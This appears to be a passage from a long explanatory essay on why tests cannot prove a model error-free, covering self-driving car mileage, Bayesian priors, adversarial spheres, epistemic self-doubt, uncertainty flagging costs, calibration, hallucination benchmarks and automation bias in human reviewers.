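Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a news report on the study, they took a benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and a confidence level of 95%. The rule of three then gives

3.00 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

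without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale. As RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) puts it, it may be impossible to gauge their safety accurately until a great many are on the roads.

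Ten years later, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has almost exactly that mileage. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. It had added about 50 million since March, so it probably passed 275 million in July.

However, federal data for June 2025 to May 2026 include one death, which *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him and drove off. People can disagree about whether the Waymo car failed. If the death counts as a failure, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, because a record with one death is weaker evidence than a record with none. The benchmark also comes from all American roads, while Waymo's own comparison leaves out freeways. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en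 271 millions de miles* reports that the company still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

Evidence about more common crashes accumulates faster. Human drivers in the same areas have 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, so about 14 million miles without one would show a lower rate. Waymo had about three such crashes, compared with the 58 expected from its benchmark, and about 180 crashes with any injury, compared with about 1,020. These counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, published a study of 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of all kinds, although in Austin the robotaxis crashed 4% more often.

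There are reasons to be cautious about the size of the advantage. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the criticism that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average car on the road mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works. The institute's president thinks current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Still, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

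That claim is much easier to establish than perfection. The cars do crash, so they aren't perfect. Even if they had driven all 271 million miles without a crash, their true crash rate could still be as high as about one per 90 million miles. Much of the mileage also comes from earlier versions of the software, and a clean record for one version wouldn't guarantee a clean record for the next.

### How the answer depends on the prior

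A 95% confidence limit isn't the probability that a model is perfect. Calculating that probability requires a prior, which describes how likely each possible error rate seemed before the test.

Suppose someone considers every error rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After n right answers in a row, the probability that the next one is right is (n + 1)/(n + 2), a formula due to Laplace. With 10,000 right answers, it is 99.99%. The probability that the next million answers are all right is

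10,001 / 1,010,001

or about 1%. And the probability that the error rate is exactly zero is still zero, as it was at the start, since a uniform prior gives no weight to any single value. No run of successes can change that.

Someone else might begin with a 1% probability that the model is perfect and spread the other 99% evenly over all error rates. A perfect model is certain to give 10,000 right answers, while a model with an error rate drawn at random from the whole range does so with probability 1/10,001. By Bayes' rule, the probability of perfection after the test is

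0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/10,001) ≈ 99%

So two people who saw the same test can end up at 0% and 99%. The table adds two more priors:

| Prior probability of perfection | Error rates if the model isn't perfect | Probability of perfection after 10,000 right answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Evenly spread from 0 to 100% | 0% |
| 1% | Evenly spread from 0 to 100% | 99% |
| One in a million | Evenly spread from 0 to 100% | 1% |
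| 1% | Evenly spread from 0 to 0.01% | 1.6% |

The 99% in the second row is less impressive than it looks, because half of the evenly spread alternatives are models that get most answers wrong, and the test eliminates those at once. Developers who have trained a good classifier worry that it misreads one scan in 50,000, as in the last row, not that its error rate is 60%. A test of 10,000 scans can hardly distinguish such a model from a perfect one. With the last row's prior, reaching 99% would take about 98 million right answers.

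A substantial prior probability of perfection is reasonable for modular addition, because a simple exact rule exists and some networks are known to learn it in training. If a network gets thousands of unseen sums right, the best explanation may well be that it has learned to add. No one can state a comparable rule for eye scans, so a prior of 1% would be little more than a guess.

Even where the calculation gives 99%, it applies only to the distribution the test cases came from, and not to scans from a new camera. No finite number of successes can raise the probability to 100% if it started lower, and if it started at 100%, testing could not have changed it. The statistician Dennis Lindley recommended keeping probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that are true or false by logic alone. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that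 it might be mistaken.

### Adversarial Spheres

A model can pass a very long series of tests without error and still be wrong on a large number of other inputs. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) showed this with a task simple enough to analyse completely. Each input is a list of 500 numbers, treated as a point in 500-dimensional space. Half of the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The model has to identify which sphere a point is on. The right answer is never ambiguous, because it depends only on the point's distance from the centre.

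The researchers trained an ordinary neural network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, then tested it on 20 million new ones. It made no errors. By the rule of three, its error rate was at most about 1.5 in 10 million.

Then they searched for errors. They started from a point that the network classified correctly, took a small step in the direction that would make the network less sure of the right answer, and rescaled the point to keep it on the same sphere. They repeated this up to 1,000 times and found points that the network got wrong. These points never left the sphere, so the training distribution could have produced them, and distribution shift did not cause the errors.

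The errors were also close to ordinary points. A random point on the inner sphere was on average 0.18 away from the nearest error that the search found, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. Random sampling missed the errors because they occupy a tiny share of the sphere, even though almost every point has one nearby.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that this isn't a quirk of one network. In d dimensions, the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error can't be much more than

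z / √d

where z is the number of standard deviations above the mean of a bell curve beyond which the remaining area equals the error rate. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, that is about 0.10. At one error in 10 million it is still only 0.23. Making errors 100,000 times rarer roughly doubles the distance to the nearest one.

They also trained a simpler network, whose workings they could read off. After rotating the axes, it calculates

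α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

and answers "outer sphere" if the total is above 1. Here the z's are the point's coordinates and the α's are numbers that the network has learned. The squares of the coordinates add up to 1 on the inner sphere and to 1.69 on the outer one, so the network is right about every point if all 500 α's lie between 1/1.69, or 0.59, and 1. If even one lies outside that range, there are errors. For example, if α₁ is 1.1, the network wrongly puts the inner point (1, 0, 0, …) on the outer sphere.

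This network, trained on a million points, also made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet most of its α's were out of range (325 of the 500 according to the paper's text, 394 according to a caption). Estimates of its error rate range from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻²⁰. It still made so few errors because a random point has a little of its length along every axis, and the α's that are too high cancel out those that are too low. At an error rate of 10⁻¹¹, a million random uses a day would produce one error in roughly 270 years, but someone looking for an error could find one immediately.

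Trained on fresh data, 50 million points in all, the same network ended up with all 500 α's in range. The researchers knew it was perfect because they had checked the α's, which determine every answer, and not because of any test on random points. Perfection was also easy to lose. When they started a network with correct α's and continued training it on a million points, its average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps it had errors that a search could find. Training rewarded higher confidence on typical points and gave no special weight to being right everywhere.

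It is unclear how far this carries over to real tasks. Gilmer and colleagues found that typical images of handwritten digits could be much farther from errors than they were in networks of the time, so the spheres' strict link between error rate and distance doesn't hold there. Their search found no errors on the spheres below 100 dimensions, though some may have existed. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that needs only a modest amount of data to make almost no errors on the spheres, even under a deliberate search. It relies on the fact that two random points on the same sphere are nearly always about 1.41 times its radius apart. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews later proofs and notes that such vulnerable points are unavoidable for some kinds of data, but not for data whose classes are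 sufficiently localized.

In the spheres example, 20 million correct answers aren't enough to distinguish a perfect network from one with most of its α's wrong, though this doesn't show that every accurate model has hidden errors. Inspecting the α's does distinguish them, but only because a sphere has an exact definition. Unlike the programs with proofs of correctness in the second section, an eye-scan classifier has no such definition to check against.

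### Should a perfect reasoner be certain of itself?

A proof that a model is always right could contain a mistake, and it isn't obvious that even a flawless reasoner could dismiss this possibility. In *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, Christensen (2007) imagines that he has proved a theorem of logic and checked the proof several times. He is extremely confident, but he wouldn't bet his house against a nickel that the proof is correct, because he has made mistakes before when checking simple sums.

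Christensen argues that his proof can't by itself remove the doubt about whether he has made a mistake. Suppose a trusted colleague tells him that someone has been putting a drug in people's coffee. It causes errors of reasoning in 99% of those who drink it, and they notice nothing except sweaty palms. His palms are sweaty. He may be one of the 1% who are immune, and his proof may be perfect, but it would be irrational for him to stay certain. If half of the drugged people's proofs are wrong, for example, his confidence should drop to about 50%. He couldn't justify keeping it at 100% by reasoning that he has proved the theorem, so it is true, and so he hasn't made a mistake in believing it.

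Christensen argues that even an agent who never reasons badly may be unable to know this about herself if she doesn't know everything. A spotless record wouldn't rule out a mistake today, and some people who seem to themselves to be thinking clearly are not. She also can't establish her reliability by listing 10,000 theorems she has proved and noting that she believes every one of them. That would be like testing a car's fuel gauge by reading it, concluding that the tank holds what it shows, and counting this as a success for the gauge.

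Christensen concludes that three ideals of rationality conflict. An ideal reasoner should be certain of every logical truth, should match her other beliefs to her evidence, and should let her opinion of her own reliability limit her confidence in her conclusions. Her evidence doesn't make her certain that she is reliable, so she can't fully satisfy all three.

The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel argued that an ideal mind would be certain of its own coherence. One of his points was that an agent with doubts would accept a bet that pays her if she is incoherent and costs her money if she is coherent. If she is coherent, she is sure to lose. Christensen replies that she loses only because she happens to be coherent. Someone who insures her house also loses money if it never burns down, and this doesn't make her irrational.

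Wolfgang Schwarz argues that an ideally rational agent doesn't need reasoning to learn more, because she already knows whatever follows from what she knows. He therefore sees reasoning as a sign of imperfection. Such an agent would have no chain of steps to doubt, but this doesn't help a classifier, which reaches its answers through a long series of calculations on hardware that can fail. Schwarz also says that ordinary reasoners can legitimately gain confidence by seeing that their proofs lead to conclusions they already knew to be true on other grounds. For a model, that means checking its answers against diagnoses from other sources.

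Another objection is that theories recommending self-doubt defeat themselves, since they sometimes imply that one should doubt the theories too. In *Akratic (Epistemic) Modesty*, a later paper, Christensen accepts this implication but denies that it refutes the theories. The objection assumes that it is never rational to hold a belief while thinking it irrational, and he sees good reasons to reject that assumption. The debate is open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* discusses an eyewitness who clearly saw a suspect and then learns that eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. It says it isn't obvious what general rule would determine how much she should lower her confidence.

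### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn this kind of doubt into a calculation. When experts report that a disaster has a tiny probability, they are giving its probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

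In their worked case, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so they give it a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, they give the catastrophe a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

or about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility of a flaw.

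Experts' arguments may be flawed more often than one time in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also mention a standard search routine in the Java programming language that contained a bug for nine years. In 1999, an analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory put the risk that it would create a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk. The collider had run for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap. The argument had used the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but if the Earth hadn't survived,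 nobody would be here to consider the question. Their corrected estimate was lower still, at under one in a trillion, so the argument's conclusion could be true even though its reasoning was flawed.

Some objections to this method have good answers. One is that doubt about an argument could lower the estimate as well as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. Another is that every argument might be flawed, but adding an independent argument reduces the chance that all of them fail. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva used three in succession. The formula also applies to the paper itself. Ord and colleagues suppose a 90% chance that they are wrong and that one should take reports at face value. The estimate in the worked case is then about one in ten million, still 100 times the report's figure.

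The weak point, as they admit, is P(X | not A), the probability of a disaster if the safety argument fails. Hardly anyone knows this probability, and the result depends directly on the guess. The formula is therefore better for exposing false precision than for producing a new number. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) uses it this way when discussing how courts should treat such experiments. It cites a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far lower than the probability of an arithmetic error.

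### The model's report and the user's belief

Let X be the event that a patient the model classifies as healthy is ill. A proof that the model never errs is the special case in which P(X | A) is zero. Suppose the proof has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, one in ten of these patients is ill. The doctor should then give each of them a one in 10,000 chance of disease, although the model outputs 100% confidence. The doctor did the same calculation when the clinic changed its camera.

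The doctor's doubt doesn't make the model's report wrong. If the model is perfect, every answer it gives with 100% confidence is right, so it is perfectly calibrated. Lowering every report to 99.99% out of humility would make its calibration very slightly worse. Christensen's argument concerns whether anyone, including the model if it can have reasons, has enough evidence to justify the 100%. An answer can be accurate without being justified, as when someone makes a lucky guess.

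The model also couldn't completely replace the doctor's doubt. Ord and colleagues point out that an argument can allow for mistakes in some of its parts, but that fully allowing for the possibility that the argument itself is flawed takes a further argument from outside it. A model that gives a probability that its own reports are unreliable has the same problem.

The doctor's doubt is also about the model as a whole. Suppose 1,000 patients receive the answer "healthy", and she puts each patient's chance of a wrong answer at one in 10,000. That figure reflects a 99.9% chance that the model has missed nobody and a 0.1% chance that it has missed about 100, rather than occasional missed cases. She has no reason to doubt the answer for one patient more than for another, so the figure can't help her choose whom to refer.

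The risk of a flaw in the proof can still affect what she does with all the patients the model calls healthy. At the costs used so far, a missed disease costs 10 and a referral 0.5, so she should send them home, at an expected cost of 0.001 each. If a missed disease cost 10,000, the expected cost would be 1, and she should refer them all. A cheaper option would be to have a second team check the proof independently. If that team would catch nine in ten flaws and finds none, the risk falls to about one in 100,000, and she can send everyone home again.

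## Whether the need fades as accuracy approaches 100%

Tests can't show that a model is perfect, but 3,000 right answers in a row are enough to say with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most 0.1%. Whether a clinic with such a model should still flag doubtful scans depends on how serious the remaining mistakes are and how many of them occur on scans where the model's confidence is low.

### When flagging pays

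Let e be the error rate and C the cost of an error. A clinic that accepts every answer expects to lose e × C per patient. Suppose it instead refers a share d of its patients, those with the lowest confidence, at a cost of R each, and that these include a share k of all the errors. If the doctors get the referred cases right, flagging pays when

k × e × C > d × R

If a clinic's model is wrong for 0.1% of patients, and the loss is 1,000 per error and 1 per referral, accepting every answer gives an expected loss of 1 per patient. If the clinic refers 1% of its patients and this catches 60% of the errors, it avoids a loss of 0.60 per patient and adds 0.01 for referrals, a net reduction of 0.59.

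The two sides are equal when

e = (d × R) / (k × C) = 0.01 / 600

which is about 0.0017%, or one error in 60,000 patients. Below that rate, referring the same 1% costs more than it saves. If the clinic picked the 1% at random, it would catch only 1% of the errors, and the break-even would be one error in 1,000. Here errors are 60 times as common among the flagged patients as among all patients, which makes the break-even error rate 60 times lower.

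Higher stakes lower the break-even in proportion. The number of patients matters only if the estimate has a fixed cost, for example for software and testing. With a fixed cost of 1,000, equal to 1,000 referrals, the break-even error rates are:

| Cost of an error | 10,000 patients | 1 million patients | 100 million patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 550 | 1 in 5,500 | 1 in 6,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 5,500 | 1 in 55,000 | 1 in 60,000 |
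| 100,000 | 1 in 550,000 | 1 in 5.5 million | 1 in 6 million |

A small clinic may have no use for an uncertainty estimate that would be worth having in a national screening programme that uses the same model.

Making a model more accurate can also make its uncertainty estimate more valuable. At an error rate of 1%, accepting every answer costs 10 per patient and flagging 1% of patients still costs 4.01, so the clinic would do better to refer everyone at a cost of 1. In this example, using the estimate costs less than either accepting every answer or referring everyone only at error rates between about 0.0017% and 0.25%. Its advantage is largest at 0.1%, where those two alternatives cost the same.

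The lower end of that range assumes that the clinic keeps flagging 1% of patients however good the model becomes, but it could flag fewer. If the model's probabilities are right, the clinic should refer only patients whose own chance of a wrong answer is above R/C, or 0.1%, because each of those referrals saves more than it costs on average. As the model improves, fewer patients will exceed that threshold, and the value of the uncertainty estimate will shrink towards zero. The estimate becomes a net loss only if the probabilities are wrong or it costs more to produce than it saves.

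### Do more accurate models know better when they are wrong?

The share of errors caught may not stay at 60%. Suppose the developers collect more labels for the kinds of scan the model flags, and retrain the model until it gets them all right. The error rate falls from 0.1% to 0.04%, but the remaining errors are the ones the old estimate missed. If the new estimate misses them too, it is useless, even though the error rate is still more than 20 times the break-even rate calculated above.

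Early studies of image classifiers suggested that confidence had become less trustworthy as accuracy improved. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found that a small network of a 1990s design had confidence that closely matched its accuracy, while a more accurate modern network was badly overconfident. On a test with 100 image categories, the average gap between confidence and accuracy for a 110-layer network was 16.5 percentage points, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.3. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues then found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) that the newest classifiers, including Vision Transformers, were among the best calibrated. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't seem to consistently worsen or improve calibration, and the network's design and training seem to matter too.

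When a model's least confident cases are referred to a person, how well its confidence ranks the cases matters more than the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv compared 523 ImageNet classifiers in 2023. One Vision Transformer reached 99% accuracy on the 47% of pictures it was most confident about. Another classifier, EfficientNet-V2-XL, couldn't reach even 95%, no matter how many of its less confident answers were set aside, because too many of its most confident answers were wrong.

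Rabanser explains why calibration alone can't fix a model that ranks its answers poorly by confidence. Suppose a model with two categories gives 1,000 answers with 99% confidence, of which five are wrong, and 1,000 with 95% confidence, of which one is wrong. Temperature scaling changes both confidence levels but keeps the first group above the second. A clinic that refers the less confident half for review will catch one of the six errors, with or without the scaling.

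Standard measures of uncertainty can also rank a less useful model higher. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) calls a measure decision-aligned if it ranks models in the same order as their average usefulness, for some weighting of the losses that users might face. For yes-or-no decisions, accuracy qualifies only if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. The Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, gives equal weight to every ratio of harm between the two mistakes. The average calibration gap doesn't qualify under any weighting.

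For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. Model A is the calibrated but unhelpful model from the first section, which gives every patient a 10% risk. Model B gives the healthy patients a 2% risk and the ill ones 80%, so its average calibration gap is 3.8 percentage points. With the costs in the eye-scan table, the clinic would refer everyone under model A, for a loss of 500. Under model B, it would treat every patient correctly and lose nothing.

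Schneider and colleagues propose choosing the weighting to reflect the decisions people are likely to face. In their experiments, measures weighted this way agreed with how useful the models were, unlike conventional measures. A developer who reports 99.9% accuracy and a tiny calibration gap has therefore not shown that the model's confidence can be used to identify the 0.1% of predictions that are wrong.

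### Current language models

On SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions from the second section, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave slightly fewer right answers than the older o4-mini but only about a third as many wrong ones. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses L points, gpt-5-thinking-mini averages 0.22 − 0.26L and o4-mini averages 0.24 − 0.75L. The older model scores higher only if L is below about 0.04, so it is the better choice only for someone willing to accept about 25 extra wrong answers for one extra right one.

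OpenAI says some unnamed models score close to 100% on this test. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran four leading models on the test's 4,326 questions at default settings and found accuracies between 37% and 71%. Web search probably explains much of the difference, since a model that can look up a fact doesn't have to recall it.

A test on which models are nearly perfect can't show much about their uncertainty estimates. At 99.9% accuracy, a model would make about four errors on SimpleQA. If low confidence flagged three of them, the true share it catches could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Measuring that share to within ten percentage points would take roughly 100 errors, which at the same accuracy would require about 100,000 questions.

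Harder questions provide more errors to study. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating and colleagues at the testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer neither gains nor loses points. Only three models in the original paper scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

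Scores have risen a great deal since. In early September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranking with an index of 44. Claude Fable 5.1 had an index of 43 and the highest accuracy, at 67%. These figures imply that Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and didn't fully answer the other 9%, so when it didn't know the answer, it usually gave a wrong one.

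Higher accuracy didn't always come with fewer errors. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.5 the highest accuracy, 57%, but an index (the percentage of questions right minus the percentage wrong) of only 20, which implies that it was wrong on about 37% of the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an index of 33 and an accuracy no higher than 57%, so it was wrong on at most 24%. More recently, accuracy and error rates have improved together. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was four points higher than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's, while its "hallucination rate" fell from 92% to 51%.

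That rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. A model can lower it by declining more often, without getting better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in September, at 1%, and a program that declined every question would score 0%. OpenAI points out that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with a little knowledge has to estimate how reliable its answer is.

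These error rates are for difficult questions, so they are weak evidence of how often the same models are wrong in ordinary use. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. This kept the test informative about errors, but scores from before and after the change aren't comparable.

### Stating the penalty in advance

Most tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential tests and found only one that gave even minimal credit. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". This holds however accurate the model is, so even a model with 99.9% accuracy would lose points on average by abstaining on the few questions it was unsure about.

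Their remedy is an "open rubric", which states the scoring rule in the question itself. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A model that has a probability p of being right expects

p − L(1 − p)

if it answers. This is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. The calculation is the same as in Chow's rule, but the model now knows the penalty before it answers.

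To test the idea, they used a simple form of uncertainty estimate. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and otherwise it abstained. Without any scoring rule in the question, the results were as follows, with the percentages of wrong answers calculated from the published scores:

| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, after the check | Wrong, after the check |
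|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for the first three models, and a third for Claude Opus 4.5, which was already declining to answer about a third of the questions. It also withheld some of each model's correct answers, which lowered accuracy for all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

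With an open rubric, the check improved the scores of all four models at every penalty, including zero, where the researchers told the models always to answer and used the second attempt to pick the better of the two. GPT-5 went from 0.50 to 0.51 with no penalty and from 0.18 to 0.30 with a penalty of 1. Without the check, the models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough at penalties of 3 and 9, where all four had negative scores and would have done better by never answering.

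Kalai and colleagues also repeated the comparison of two smaller models. Without a stated rule, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and o4-mini 20.6%. When the question said that only right answers counted and that the model should make its best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. This suggests that GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first case came from declining questions it could sometimes have answered rather than from knowing less.

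The experiment is still far from the case of 99.9% accuracy. If an error is 1,000 times as bad as a referral, the corresponding penalty is 999, and a model should answer only when it is more than 99.9% sure. The largest penalty in the experiment corresponds to a threshold of 90%. Users also rarely state a penalty when they ask a question, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a model needs to judge for itself how serious a mistake would be. The scoring also does not allow for an answer such as "I would guess...", which may be more useful than either a bare answer or a refusal.

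They also warn against using a calibration gap to measure hallucination, because a model that gives only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence, has no gap.

### People who check a system that is nearly always right

People get worse at finding errors as the errors become rarer, which is a problem for a clinic that has doctors check every answer instead of using confidence estimates. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff found that this effect largely disappeared when people could take back their last response, so some of the misses came from pressing a key too quickly rather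 than from failing to look.

Steady performance can also make people stop checking. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. They also had to spot faults that the system missed. People caught about a third of these faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. In a second experiment, people who only had to watch the gauges did equally well in both conditions, which suggests that people in the first experiment missed faults because of how they divided their attention.

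Better systems can lead to worse decisions. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the applications, accepted its recommendations more often and made less accurate assessments than those with the worse one.

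Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists correctly assessed 82% of the mammograms with a correct suggestion and 46% of those with a wrong one. Inexperienced radiologists correctly assessed 80% and 20%.

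None of these experiments used a system that was right 99.9% of the time, and near that level inattention can do only limited harm. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 5% to 0.1%, and the doctors who check it respond by missing half of its errors instead of a tenth. The share of patients with an uncorrected error still falls from 0.5% to 0.05%. Even if the doctors accepted everything, it would be only 0.1%. Complacency is much more dangerous if conditions change. If a new camera cuts the model's accuracy to 70%, doctors who accept everything will give 30% of their patients the wrong diagnosis.

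An uncertainty estimate can make checking easier by raising the share of errors among the cases people look at. In the example at the start of this section, 6% of the flagged answers are wrong, compared with 0.1% of all answers. If the luggage experiment is a guide, doctors will miss fewer of the errors in the flagged answers because errors are more common there. But the unflagged answers contain the remaining 40% of the errors, at a rate of about one in 2,500, and doctors who trust the flags will have little reason to check those answers.

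### When warnings cost more than they save

The case against keeping the estimates is that most warnings from a very accurate model are false alarms. In the same example, 9,400 of the 10,000 patients flagged in every million already had the right diagnosis. At the break-even error rate of one in 60,000, the flags catch ten errors and send 9,990 people for needless checks. A model that refers patients this often may also be much less useful to a busy clinic, although the formula includes that loss only if the clinic adds it to the cost of a referral.

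Hospitals have long had this problem with simpler warnings. Drew, Harris and colleagues counted more than 2.5 million alarms over 31 days from patient monitors in intensive-care units with 77 beds (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). They examined 12,671 alarms for irregular heartbeats and judged 88.8% of them false. A review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of computer warnings about drug safety. Some of those overrides were probably right, but a doctor who has learned to dismiss warnings may also dismiss one that matters. If tired doctors spend as long as before on each flagged patient but spot only half of the errors, the break-even error rate doubles to one in 30,000.

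The people who receive the referrals also make mistakes, which the condition for flagging has so far ignored. If they are wrong about a share h of the flagged patients, flagging pays only when

(k × e) / d > h + R / C

The left side is the model's error rate on the flagged patients, which is 6% in the example. On the right, R/C is only 0.1%, so the right side is almost entirely h, the doctors' error rate on the same patients. If h is 5%, the net saving falls from 0.59 to 0.09 per patient. If h is 6%, the clinic would do slightly better to accept the model's answers.

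Doctors' own errors could end the benefit of referrals long before the model's error rate falls to the break-even point of one in 60,000. Suppose the model's error rate is 0.01%, and it flags 1% of patients, who include 60% of those it gets wrong. The model is wrong about 0.6% of the flagged patients, and a doctor would have to be wrong about fewer than 0.5% of them to be worth consulting. The flagged scans are also likely to be the ones doctors find hardest.

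If no doctor can read a scan better than the model, a clinic may need an alternative to a doctor's review for cases where the model's prediction is uncertain. The uncertainty estimate could then be useful for choosing which patients should have a second photograph or a different kind of examination.
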